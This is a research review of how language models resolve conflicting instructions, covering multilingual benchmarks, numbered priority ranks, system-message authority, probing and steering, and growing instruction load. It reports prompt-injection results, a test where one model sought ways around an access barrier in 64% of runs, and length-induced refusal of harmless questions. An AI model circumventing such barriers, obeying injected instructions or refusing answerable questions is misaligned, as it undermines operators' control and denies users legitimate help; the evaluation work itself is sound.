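A higher-ranked instruction should still apply when a lower-ranked one is in another language, as when a school sets a rule in English and a student writes in Hindi. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called XIH-Bench. The benchmark pairs a higher-ranked instruction in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese with a lower-ranked one in each of the same six languages, while keeping the underlying task the same. Its 78,894 test cases cover formatting rules, a choice between translating a passage and answering questions about it, access codes, and personas.

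Some models follow instructions less well in Hindi even without a conflict, so a raw score would mix two problems. Moon and colleagues therefore divide the score with a conflict by the score without one:

hierarchy compliance rate = score with conflict / score without conflict.

By this measure, which is the share of its normal performance that a model keeps, GPT-4o's IHEval averages of 70.0% and 91.9% would give 76%. This share is not directly comparable with IH-Benchmark's pass rates.

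GPT-5 kept more than 95% of its performance in every language, but language affected the performance of most other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71% when the higher-ranked instruction was in English and 56% when it was in Chinese. Lower-ranked instructions were also harder to override when they were in English. Across the 13 models, the average was 65.6% when the system message was in English and the tool output was in Hindi, and 51.1% when the languages were swapped.

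Models therefore seem more likely to follow an instruction, whatever its rank, when it is in a language they follow well. Moon and colleagues suggest that this effect comes from the model's training. In their results, higher-ranked instructions worked best in Chinese for Qwen3 30B, a Chinese model, and in German for Mistral Small, a French company's model. A deployer who tests only in English could miss the problem.

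Models did slightly better when the two instructions were in different languages. Twelve of the 13 showed this effect, which averaged 3.0 points. Moon and colleagues think a change of language may help a model keep the instructions apart, but they did not examine the models' internal workings to check.

XIH-Bench and IH-Benchmark also differ on which conflicts are hardest. In XIH-Bench, models kept an average of 45.2% of their performance when a user contradicted the system message, and 60.9% when tool output contradicted the user. In IH-Benchmark, tool output caused more trouble than users did. The two studies used different models, but that cannot be the only reason their results differ, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 61% in XIH-Bench and 91% in IH-Benchmark. The tasks and measures differ too, so neither study's ranking of conflicts by difficulty should be treated as general.

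### Up to twelve ranks

So far, each conflict has been between two instructions ranked by message type. But a coding agent may read rules from its maker, a company, a project folder and an individual user, and a group chat may contain administrators and ordinary members who all write user messages. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tests whether models can follow an order of priority stated in the prompt. In its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from IHEval's, attach numbered ranks to individual instructions within one message and tell the model that the lower number takes priority.

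A programming task might include a rule at rank 7 to indent code with four spaces and a rule at rank 3 to use tabs. The model should use tabs, wherever the two rules appear, because a lower number means higher priority. The benchmark has 427 coding tasks with up to twelve ranks and 426 general tasks with up to seven. The ranks are random, so a model cannot guess which instruction takes priority from what usually matters more. The conflicts are open, with no disguised instructions or tricks.

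Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7% of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. These figures are much lower than those from IH-Benchmark, but the scoring is also far stricter. To pass a task, a model must satisfy every instruction that survives the conflicts, and on coding tasks, its code must also work. The general tasks have about 13 surviving instructions each. A model that satisfied each of 13 instructions 94% of the time, independently, would pass only about 45% of such tasks (0.94¹³). Human checks of the benchmark suggest that even a perfect model might score only about 80%, because some instructions or scoring rules are faulty.

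A separate test gives better evidence that the conflicts themselves are hard. Zhang and colleagues made versions of the coding tasks with six, eight and twelve ranks, keeping the number of surviving instructions the same. The six-rank version had no conflicts and the twelve-rank version had up to eleven. From the six-rank to the twelve-rank version, accuracy fell by 7 points for the least affected of six models and by 24 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harsh scoring cannot explain the fall, since all three versions used it. However, the numbers of ranks, conflicts and total instructions all rose together, so the test cannot separate their effects.

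More reasoning helped, up to a point. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with reasoning off and 60.9% at high effort. The two Claude models did worse at low effort than with reasoning off. With reasoning off, they worked through the conflicts in the visible reply, but at low effort they did not.

The way the prompt expressed the ranks also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the ranks with scores, where the higher number wins, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about eight points on coding. Adjusting those scores slightly, without altering their order, changed the outcome on 16% of GPT-5.4's coding tasks, although some of that may be ordinary variation between runs. The models placed in nearly the same order under both formats, so the benchmark is more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how well any one of them does.

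*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested 14 open-weight models and found that none followed a declared order of even two ranks in 95% of usable replies.

### The laboratories' own tests

The newest models in IH-Benchmark are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The available scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, come from the company's own safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It gives a success rate of 99.99% against users who try to override system or developer instructions. The rate against instructions planted in outside content is 99.79%, up from 96.23%.

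These figures suggest large progress since GPT-4o's 70%, but the tests are too different to compare directly. OpenAI produced the test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also used the GPT-Red approach to train the model. The 99.99% therefore partly measures resistance to a familiar kind of attack.

OpenAI also commissioned an evaluation with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, which drew on 1,810 attacks that try to redirect an agent through outside content. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, Astra's 8.5% would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, so the gap from the 99.79% result is smaller than it looks. The figure for 15 attempts is more useful to someone defending a system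 against a persistent attacker.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 also had few failures when attacks came directly through chat and more when they came through tools and outside content. This matches IH-Benchmark's averages but not XIH-Bench's, though OpenAI's tests use deliberate attacks and XIH-Bench mostly uses plain contradictions.

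OpenAI is also one of the few sources of figures for the developer rank, since IHEval, IH-Benchmark and XIH-Bench have no separate developer message. In its tests, GPT-5 Mini, an older and smaller model, followed developer instructions over conflicting user instructions 83% of the time, and system instructions over conflicting developer instructions 86% of the time.

Hierarchy scores do not cover every limit a model meets while working. In another test, OpenAI placed models in simulated office jobs just after they had run into a barrier they were supposed to respect, such as an error message denying access to a file. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 99.99% on the hierarchy test, did so in 19%.

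## What decides the winner: position, role, label and wording

Suppose a language model acting as a maths tutor follows the school's rule against giving final answers, even when a student asks for one. The rule came first in the prompt, arrived in a system message and read like a policy, and any of these could explain why the model followed it. If the model favours whatever comes first, it will follow the rule only while the rule stays first. If it favours official-sounding text, it will also obey a student who writes like a head teacher. The instruction hierarchy requires the model to prioritize the rule because it came in a system message.

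Benchmark averages cannot separate the effects of position, role and label, because a system message usually differs from a user message in all three. A model may also score well through a shortcut it learned in training, such as favouring text near the start. Failures are also hard to interpret, because a tutor that gives away an answer its system message told it to withhold may have ignored the system role, or may have given it some weight but less than the latest message.

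### Same words, different delivery

*Position, Role or Label?* introduces WhoWins, a benchmark that puts the same wording in different positions, roles and message layouts. Each of its 1,080 scenarios combines a task with up to five instructions, and a reply can follow only one of them. In one scenario, the model must write account data, and each instruction specifies a different style for the field names, such as snake_case or camelCase. Other scenarios concern which tool to call first, where to save a file, how to order three steps, or whether to carry out an action at all.

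The instructions come from five sources: the operator (the company running the agent), a project's configuration file, the user, a tool result, and a note the model saved in an earlier session. The first two are both in the system message, or in the developer message on OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Each line except the user's has a short label above it that names its source.

The researchers tested 14 open-weight models from three families, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They ran the Qwen models with reasoning off and on, for a total of 26 configurations. Software scored 1,887,356 replies. The percentages below cover only "decided" replies, in which the model chose an option that exactly one source had requested. In the main experiment, this excludes 14% of usable replies for the most decisive configuration and 54% for gpt-oss-20b, which often took no action or produced something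 the software could not classify.

### First line or last message

One experiment tested the user's line against the saved note, placing both either in the message that stated the task or in separate user messages before it. Whichever line came first won 72% to 95% of decided replies when both were in one message, but only 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. For Qwen3-14B with reasoning off, the first line's share fell from 85% to 26%. The wording, order and role stayed the same, so the change must come from how the text was divided into messages.

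The first line also had the advantage when two lines within the system message contradicted each other; the second won only 11% to 36% of the time. If a company appends a correction to the end of its system message, the model may therefore still follow the old rule.

When the two conflicting lines were in different messages, the Qwen models usually followed the later one, though its advantage depended on where the task was. On Qwen 3, that advantage shrank by 17 to 29 percentage points when both lines came before the task. A line placed after the task may read as a correction to it.

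The first-line advantage does not hold for every model and prompt. In the ConInstruct tests, which put both conflicting constraints in one user message, GPT-4o tended to follow the later one. Those requests were longer than the ones in WhoWins and contained many other constraints, and WhoWins did not test GPT-4o, so either the prompts or the model could explain the different results.

### What the system role adds

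The model families differed sharply in how they treated the operator's message. The first two rows of this table show shares of decided replies, and the last two show changes in percentage points. The second row includes lines from the configuration file because they are also in the system or developer message.

| Measure | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later line wins when neither is in the system or developer message | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
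| Line in the system or developer message wins when sent first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| Effect of using the real role instead of a label, in tool and file tasks | −6 to −49 | −9 to −30 | −11 to −14 |
| Effect of sending the real system or developer message last | +20 to +48 | Not possible | +12 to +20 |

On Qwen 3, order mattered far more than the system role. The models followed an operator's line at the start even less often than an early line from a user, tool or note. Order had little effect on the gpt-oss models, which usually followed the developer message. This fits OpenAI's training on the hierarchy, but training may not be the whole explanation, because the two families also use different chat formats and gpt-oss has only two models.

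The gpt-oss figures are also higher because they exclude replies that took no action, many of which asked for missing content. When the researchers counted every usable reply, gpt-oss-120b followed the early operator's line 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 35%. Qwen3.5-122B, which is similar in size to gpt-oss-120b, did so about 30% of the time.

To separate role from label, the researchers sent the operator's line either in the real system message or in a user message with the same label above it. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the real system message did worse in all 26 configurations, contrary to what a developer would expect. This is possibly because the chat formats put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the operator's line sat beside those descriptions when it used the real role and after them when it used the label.

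Tool descriptions probably do not explain everything. No configuration showed a clear drop in formatting tasks, which offered no tools of their own. Tasks about ordering steps or refusing an action did offer tools, but in those tasks the real role helped gpt-oss by 19 to 26 points while it hurt most Qwen configurations. The best evidence that gpt-oss responds to the role itself comes from messages sent last, where a real developer message won 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for the same text with a label in a user message.

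Sending a rule last could make a model more likely to follow it, but Qwen 3 followed the late rule more than half the time in only three of ten configurations. A preference for recent text would also make a model more likely to follow an instruction planted in a tool result.

Most WhoWins instructions are a single line, and longer prompts can change the result. The researchers placed each instruction from 50 tool and file scenarios inside realistic text, including operator prompts of about 200 words. The operator's success rate fell from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b and from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b. On the Qwen models, it rose in some configurations and fell in others.

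When a user's instruction conflicted with one in a tool result, models followed the user more often than not in every configuration, consistent with the intended hierarchy. Part of that gap is unrelated to priority, because even without a conflict, models followed the same instruction more often when it came from a user than from a tool, by up to 25 points.

### From two instructions to five

An agent may find conflicting instructions in its system message, a project file and a tool result all at once. Testing every combination would be expensive, so it would help if results from pairs could forecast the larger conflicts. Luce's choice axiom, from the mathematical theory of choice, describes a case in which they can. It gives each option i a positive strength v(i), and the probability that i wins within a set S is

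P(i wins in S) = v(i) / (sum of v(j) over every option j in S).

Suppose the school's rule has strength 6, the student's request 3, and an instruction on the worksheet 1. When only the rule and the request compete, the rule wins 6/9 of the time, or 67%. When all three compete, the rule wins 60% of the time, the request 30% and the worksheet instruction 10%. The odds between the rule and the request are two to one in both cases, because under the axiom, adding a third option never changes the odds between the first two.

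Real choices don't necessarily work this way. For example, two models could each rank three lines by preference on each run and follow the highest-ranked one present.

| Order of preference | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50% | 20% |
| B, A, C | 20% | 50% |
| C, B, A | 30% | 0% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 30% |

The two models give the same results in tests on pairs, so more of these tests would not tell them apart. In both models, A and B each beat the other half the time, and each beats C 70% of the time. With all three lines present, the first model follows A in 50% of cases and B in 20%, while the second does the reverse. Luce's rule would fit strengths of 7, 7 and 3 to both models and predict 41%, 41% and 18%, which is wrong for both.

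The researchers therefore fitted several forecasting rules to the two-way conflicts in WhoWins and tested them on conflicts among three and five instructions. They gave each rule a log score, the average logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what the model actually did, and converted it to a share:

share recovered = (score of the rule − score of a uniform guess) / (score of the reference − score of a uniform guess).

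The reference uses how often each source won in each set and order. A rule that treats all options as equally likely scores 0%, and one that matches the reference scores 100%.

| What the forecast uses | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the conflicting lines | 50–62% | 5–50% | 1–27% |
| Order, and whether each line comes before or after the task | 60–76% | 19–62% | 6–32% |

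Including the task's position improved the forecast in all 26 configurations. Adding a Luce strength for each source to a forecast that used the order of the lines helped for both gpt-oss models and ten of the 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only three of the ten Qwen 3 configurations.

The strengths alone show the same contrast between model families. Based on the published log scores, strengths alone recover about 35% of the gap for Qwen3-14B without reasoning, while order alone recovers 62%. For gpt-oss-120b, strengths recover about 42%, compared with 27% for order.

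Pairwise tests therefore predict the outcome of larger conflicts fairly well on Qwen 3 but poorly on gpt-oss. They cannot reliably predict the winner in individual cases for either model. Even the reference matched the actual winner in only 44% to 70% of replies, because results varied between scenarios and repeated runs.

WhoWins also tested cases where several sources ask for the same thing. The option with more sources behind it won 66% to 75% of decided replies, close to the 68% or 69% that the fitted strengths predicted. Each agreeing source added its own strength, and the agreement itself had little or no extra effect.

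### Preferred content and claimed authority

WhoWins balances which source carries which instruction, so that a model's bias toward one kind of output, which can be strong, does not distort the comparison. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on 100 writing tasks, combined with six pairs of contradictory rules such as writing in capitals or in lowercase. It swapped the rules between the system and user messages. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time. When the two rules conflicted, average compliance with the system message ranged from 10% for Qwen2.5-7B to 46% for GPT-4o mini.

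To measure a model's preference for one rule over another, Geng and colleagues put both in the user message, in each order, and calculated

constraint bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of replies that follow each rule. A model that follows the lowercase rule in 60% of replies and the capitals rule in 20% has a bias of 0.5. Many of the measured biases were larger than that. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, at least ten sentences to fewer than five, and leaving out certain keywords to including them. They differed on length, with Qwen2.5-7B favouring under 50 words and Llama 3.1 8B over 300. A test that always put the lowercase rule in the system message would mistake this habit for obedience.

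Geng and colleagues then asked whether models respond more to social standing than to message roles. They put both rules in one user message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to an article in *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a large majority of experts and a minority. The table covers only replies that followed exactly one rule, and shows how often three models followed the one attributed to the CEO, *Nature* or the majority.

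| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 54% | 57% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 70% | 73% | 78% |

Every social cue scored higher than the system role, and Geng and colleagues suggest that models learned these cues from ordinary text before developers taught them about roles. The comparison is uneven, though, because the social tests varied the order of the rules and which rule had the higher status, so a model that ignored status would score about 50%. Qwen's 54% for the CEO is barely above that, and Claude followed the intern more often than the CEO.

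In the system-role tests, by contrast, the favoured rule always came first and in a separate message. WhoWins found that newer Qwen models often neglect an early message even without a system role, so much of Qwen's rise from 14% to 54% could be due to the change in layout. The evidence for consensus is firmer, since all three models scored well above 50%. Oddly, though, actual agreement between sources gave little advantage in WhoWins.

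Telling the model which rule to prioritize worked better than relying on the role. In an earlier version of the paper, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled the two rules Constraint 1 and Constraint 2 and said which to follow if they conflicted. With this guidance in the user message, GPT-4o followed the favoured rule 75% of the time, up from 47% with the system role alone. Llama 3.1 70B went from 14% to 80%. All six models did better, some only slightly, when the labelled guidance was in the user message rather than the system message, so the wording of the guidance mattered more than the role it was given. Without the labels, the same guidance did not improve GPT-4o's results.

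Reasoning can also help a model apply a stated priority. In WhoWins, Qwen3.5-122B followed numbered ranks in 76% of decided replies with reasoning off and 95% with it on.

Users will seldom learn that a model dropped an instruction. WhoWins found that at most 2.92% of decided replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged, though its search for set phrases in the visible reply may have missed some unusual wordings. Geng and colleagues found rates from 0.1% for Qwen2.5-7B to 20% for Llama 3.1 70B.

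Models often failed to resolve a conflict correctly even when they mentioned it. After mentioning a conflict, Llama 3.1 70B followed the user's rule in 38% of cases and the system's in 31%. GPT-4o almost never followed the user's rule after mentioning a conflict, but it satisfied neither rule about half the time.

### The System Authority Delta

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, measured how much the system message adds to an instruction's chance of winning. They used 41 pairs of contradictory instructions about language, format and style. For each pair, they first put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message. As a control, they then put both in a single user message. The System Authority Delta, or SAD, is the difference:

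SAD is the share of replies that follow the system instruction minus the share that follow the same instruction when it comes first in a shared user message.

If the tutor follows the school's rule in 70% of conflicts, but in only 50% when the rule and the request are in the same user message, its SAD is +0.20. The eight models fell into three groups.

| Group | Models and SAD |
|---|---|
| System message helps | Gemma 4 31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20), Gemma 4 E4B (+0.19) |
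| Little effect | Gemma 3 27B (+0.02), Gemma 4 E2B (−0.03) |
| System message hurts | Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama 3.3 70B (−0.26), Llama 3.1 8B (−0.29) |

All eight models followed instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them, so the differences do not come from lack of ability. Gemma 3 is a useful check on the measure because its SAD should be close to zero. Its chat template has no system role and adds the system text to the user's message.

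A negative SAD does not show that a model treats the system role as a reason to disobey. Moving an instruction from a shared user message to the system message changes its role, but it also puts the two instructions in separate messages. In WhoWins, the first line lost 20 to 61 points from this separation alone, even when both messages had the user role. The Llama and Qwen scores could reflect the same effect. SAD may also understate how much the role helps gpt-oss-20b. Its SAD is positive even though separation took 20 points from the first line in WhoWins.

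Balp-Straffon and colleagues also varied the wording around each instruction. Wording that stressed the system message's authority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points and barely affected Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's wording dismissed all earlier instructions, both Llama models followed the system message in at most 2% of cases. Gemma 4 31B mostly complied under every wording tested.

### Readable signals and causes

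Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues investigated whether the model had no internal signal about the conflict, or had one and still sided with the user. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict which instruction the reply would follow. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

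The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. However, a classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of wording scored 0.80, because some instructions nearly always win. The activations therefore added 0.17. The best probes on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.95 and 0.93, against 0.75 and 0.77 for the simpler classifier. Both probes used activations from the reply itself, at the last token for Qwen and the first for gpt-oss, so their scores are weaker evidence of a signal that precedes the reply.

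High probe accuracy is not very surprising, because a model that sometimes follows the system message and sometimes the user must differ internally between the two cases. The probes also did not reveal one general signal for priority. A probe trained on one category of instruction averaged only 0.50 on the other categories for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b.

A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose two activations, x and y, rise and fall together on ordinary prompts, but only x affects the reply. A probe that reads y can predict the outcome, but changing y will not affect it. Correlations like this also allow several different probes to succeed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the three probing methods found directions that all separated the outcomes well, even though they were far from parallel and two of the three pairs were nearly perpendicular.

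To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations while the model was writing. This technique, called steering, replaces the activations h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is a chosen direction and α sets the strength of the push. They tried it on four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and two different opening words. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system message in a share of 0.132 of replies. The researchers then trained a separate probe for each conflict and averaged the four directions. Steering along this average at layer 12 raised system compliance to 0.530.

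The direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised compliance to only 0.156. If accurate prediction identified the cause, this direction should have worked best. The four probe directions also did poorly when used individually, reaching 0.11 to 0.26, while a single direction made by averaging them reached 0.395 at the same strength.

Steering along the averaged direction clearly changes what Llama 3.1 8B does, but this does not prove that the model normally uses that direction to resolve conflicts, because strong steering can produce the expected result by other means. In one example, the system message required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense. The steered model replied in the future tense, with a gloomy answer that barely addressed the question. The scoring software still counted this as following the system message.

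The researchers screened out broken text such as endless repetition. This mattered because another direction appeared to reach 0.276 when 98% of its output was repetition. Even the best setting left two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction almost unchanged. The steering result comes from one model and four conflicts over form and style, so it is weak evidence about how models handle conflicts over safety.

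## What happens as instructions multiply and prompts grow longer

The tutor with thirty formatting rules could break one even though nothing else in the prompt contradicted it. Instruction load is the number of instructions a model must satisfy at once. People often confuse it with three other kinds of load: the length of the input, the length of the answer, and the difficulty of a task the model must do while following the rules. A student could impose all four by pasting in a textbook chapter and asking for a ten-page study guide that proves every theorem and follows thirty rules.

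The four usually rise together, since more rules make a longer prompt and often a longer answer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, describes an experiment by Wang and Sun that separated two of them. Models read a stream of updates to named items and had to give the latest value of each. With the length of the stream fixed, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two items to track, but less than 5% of the time with 46. Having more things to track can therefore make a model less accurate even if the prompt gets no longer.

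Saying that load divides the model's attention describes the behaviour well enough but does not yet explain it. The phrase sounds like an explanation because language models contain a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each earlier token influences the next. To explain a dropped rule this way, researchers would have to show that the rule's tokens lose influence as load grows, and that restoring their influence restores compliance. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, suggests that a hard task crowds the rule out of the model's internal state, but measured only the replies. Gong and Zhang, whose work Kutomanov also describes, looked inside small models that they had trained on a memory task. Attention spread out more as the task required a longer memory, which is suggestive but only a correlation.

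### The arithmetic of independent rules

Suppose a model follows each rule 98% of the time, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another. The chance that it follows all n rules is then 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% for 10 rules, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100. The model is equally good at following each rule in all three cases, so a steep fall in perfect answers does not by itself show that adding rules makes a model worse at following each one.

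Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested whether real models follow this pattern. They gave models 216 writing tasks, each with between one and ten rules, such as "exactly two bullet points" or "at least 400 words". The task stayed the same as rules were added, the rules were compatible, and a program checked whether each one was followed. The table compares their results with the arithmetic, using each model's average success rate per rule.

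| Model | Rule kept when alone | Each rule kept among ten | All ten, predicted from the rate alone | All ten, predicted from the rate among ten | All ten, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |

All four models did worse than their success rates on single rules predict. The extra rules made each rule slightly harder to follow, and these small losses compound quickly. Multiplying the lower per-rule rates together, though, gives nearly the right rate for following all the rules at once. Harada and colleagues tested this more carefully on six models, using a separate success rate for each type of rule. Their predictions for ten rules were off by 34 percentage points on average when they used rates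 measured on single rules, and by 2 when they used rates measured among ten rules.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 14 models with up to twelve rules and found an average correlation of 0.017 between failing one rule and failing another, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Vasileva concluded that performance collapses because individual failures accumulate, not because particular pairs of rules interfere. Compliance with rules about relations between parts of the text fell 2.4 times as fast as compliance with rules about words, and a rule's difficulty on its own did not predict how fast compliance fell. Scores levelled off at about 16%, whereas multiplying the success rates for individual rules would give a figure that heads towards zero, but the test stopped at twelve rules.

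Failures to follow different instructions are not always independent. When Vasileva had models pick out images that met several conditions, the correlation between failures was 0.89, because a model that misperceived the scene tended to fail several conditions together. Rules can also interfere with each other in text tasks. In a second test by Harada and colleagues, models wrote short programs under up to six style rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but 2% of the time when all six applied. One of the other five rules required a software licence notice, and the usual licence text runs well past 80 characters unless the model breaks up the lines. That may be why compliance fell, in which case the cause was a soft conflict between the two rules rather than the number of rules.

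Using GPT-4o as the judge instead of the program can hide much of the decline, because GPT-4o passes many replies that break a rule. With five rules, the program passed 57% of replies and GPT-4o passed 82%. With ten rules, the program passed 21% and GPT-4o passed 66%.

### From ten rules to hundreds

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, went much further with a benchmark called IFScale. It asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words, and measures the share of those words that appear. The best of 20 models managed 68% at 500. The models declined in three ways:

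- **Threshold:** o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, stayed almost perfect up to a critical number of words and then became erratic.
- **Linear:** GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost ground steadily.
- **Exponential:** GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early.

Most errors at high counts were omissions, and models tended to omit words late in the list more often than early ones. According to Kutomanov's summary, this bias peaked at 150 to 200 words, and errors were spread evenly again at the highest counts. A company that adds a new rule to the bottom of a long list may therefore be putting it where the model is most likely to omit it. This bias is separate from the order effects between contradictory lines, because the instructions here don't contradict each other.

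Scoring a report by the share of required words it contains is lenient, since one with 490 of 500 gets 98%. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) used the strictest score, the share of answers that break no rule. Five models each wrote short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a set number of paragraphs, a set first word, a set closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Each percentage below comes from 160 essays. The last column shows what Claude Sonnet 5 would have scored if it had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten rules.

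| Rules | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 35B | Qwen 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 85% | 73% | 59% | 94% | 94% |
| 20 | 83% | 59% | 45% | 35% | 75% | 88% |
| 40 | 31% | 12% | 10% | 9% | 24% | 77% |
| 80 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 60% |

At 120 and 160 rules, no model wrote an essay that followed every rule. The gap between the last two columns is more striking than it looks, because the five fixed rules are harder than the rules about words. The average rule therefore gets easier as the list grows, so Sonnet 5 should have beaten the constant rate.

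Eliav found the same collapse when counting only the five fixed rules, so having more rules to break cannot by itself explain it. Some of the five must have become much harder to keep once the essay also had to contain or avoid dozens of words. Every required word takes up some of the essay's limited room. A model that got the paragraph count wrong every time would score zero even if it kept 79 of its 80 rules, so the zeros do not mean that the models ignored most of their rules.

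How the developer presented the rules mattered less than how many there were, and no presentation was best for every model. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system message to the user message raised the share of rules followed by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku, lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, and made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. Writing 80 rules as prose or as a table, instead of a plain list, changed the other models' results by at most 2.5 points but lowered Gemini Flash's by 11 and 15 points, respectively. Many of Gemini Flash's failed replies contained only leftover notes from checking the rules, with no essay.

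Kutomanov tried to remove interference between rules by having a model replace words in a meaningless text. Each rule was to swap one word for another, so there was nothing to interpret and no rule made another harder to satisfy. The experiment measured "instruction capacity", the number of rules a model can be given while still getting 95% of replacements right. GPT-4o mini's capacity was 37 or 38 rules, based on 642,430 replacements, and about half that when replacements were densest. The model dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models, but the experiment does show that a model can fail to follow rules even when they don't conflict.

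All of these tests weight every rule equally. Breaking the school's ban on answers would count the same as using a stray exclamation mark, so the scores cannot show whether an overloaded model drops trivial rules first.

### Long inputs

A short list of rules can still fail if it sits inside a long prompt. The best-known result comes from Liu and colleagues' *Lost in the Middle*, which Kutomanov summarises. Models answered questions most accurately when the relevant passage was at the very beginning or end of the input, and noticeably less accurately when it was in the middle, even if they were built for long inputs.

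Models also find a passage much more easily when it shares words with the question. NoLiMa, another benchmark in Kutomanov's review, removed those shared words, so models had to connect the question and the passage by meaning. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their accuracy on short inputs, although all 13 accepted at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%. Rules seldom share words with the requests that would break them, as with "Do not give final answers" and "solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0". NoLiMa is therefore probably a better guide than tests with shared words to how well models apply rules in long prompts, though it tests facts rather than rules.

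Newer models handle much longer inputs. In a second experiment, Eliav placed invented facts about 8,780 fictional star systems, guilds and creatures in inputs of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. All five models recalled facts almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond that, accuracy depended on the model and the layout. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku recalled 38% of the facts when they were in plain text but 82% to 87% when they were in other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored between 67% and 87%, and Gemini Flash between 93% and 100%.

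As inputs grew longer, models declined to answer more often, but no model invented an answer in 5,760 replies to questions about facts the text never gave. Eliav also asked questions containing a false detail, such as the wrong diameter for a star, that the models could have corrected from the text. Claude Haiku declined none of these questions at 2,000 tokens but 90% at 128,000, and Sonnet 5 declined 79% at 512,000. The questions were harmless and the text contained the answers, so this is a kind of over-refusal caused by length alone.

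### Long answers and a second task

Models can also stop following instructions partway through a long answer. LongGenBench, again in Kutomanov's account, tested models on answers of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, with requirements for particular places in the text. Models began to depart from the requirements after about 4,000 tokens. Qwen2 72B met only 24% of them in answers of 16,000 tokens, and around 45% of the long answers degenerated into repetition.

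Mittal tested the fourth kind of load by adding a second task to prompts that already asked for a piece of writing with a format rule. The second task was a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a news article to summarise, or one, three or five maths problems. There were 15 types of format rule, and a program checked whether models followed them. The table shows how often they did.

| Model | No second task | One maths problem | Five maths problems | Article to summarise |
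|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 86% | 84% | 67% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 79% | 72% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 82% | 70% | 87% |

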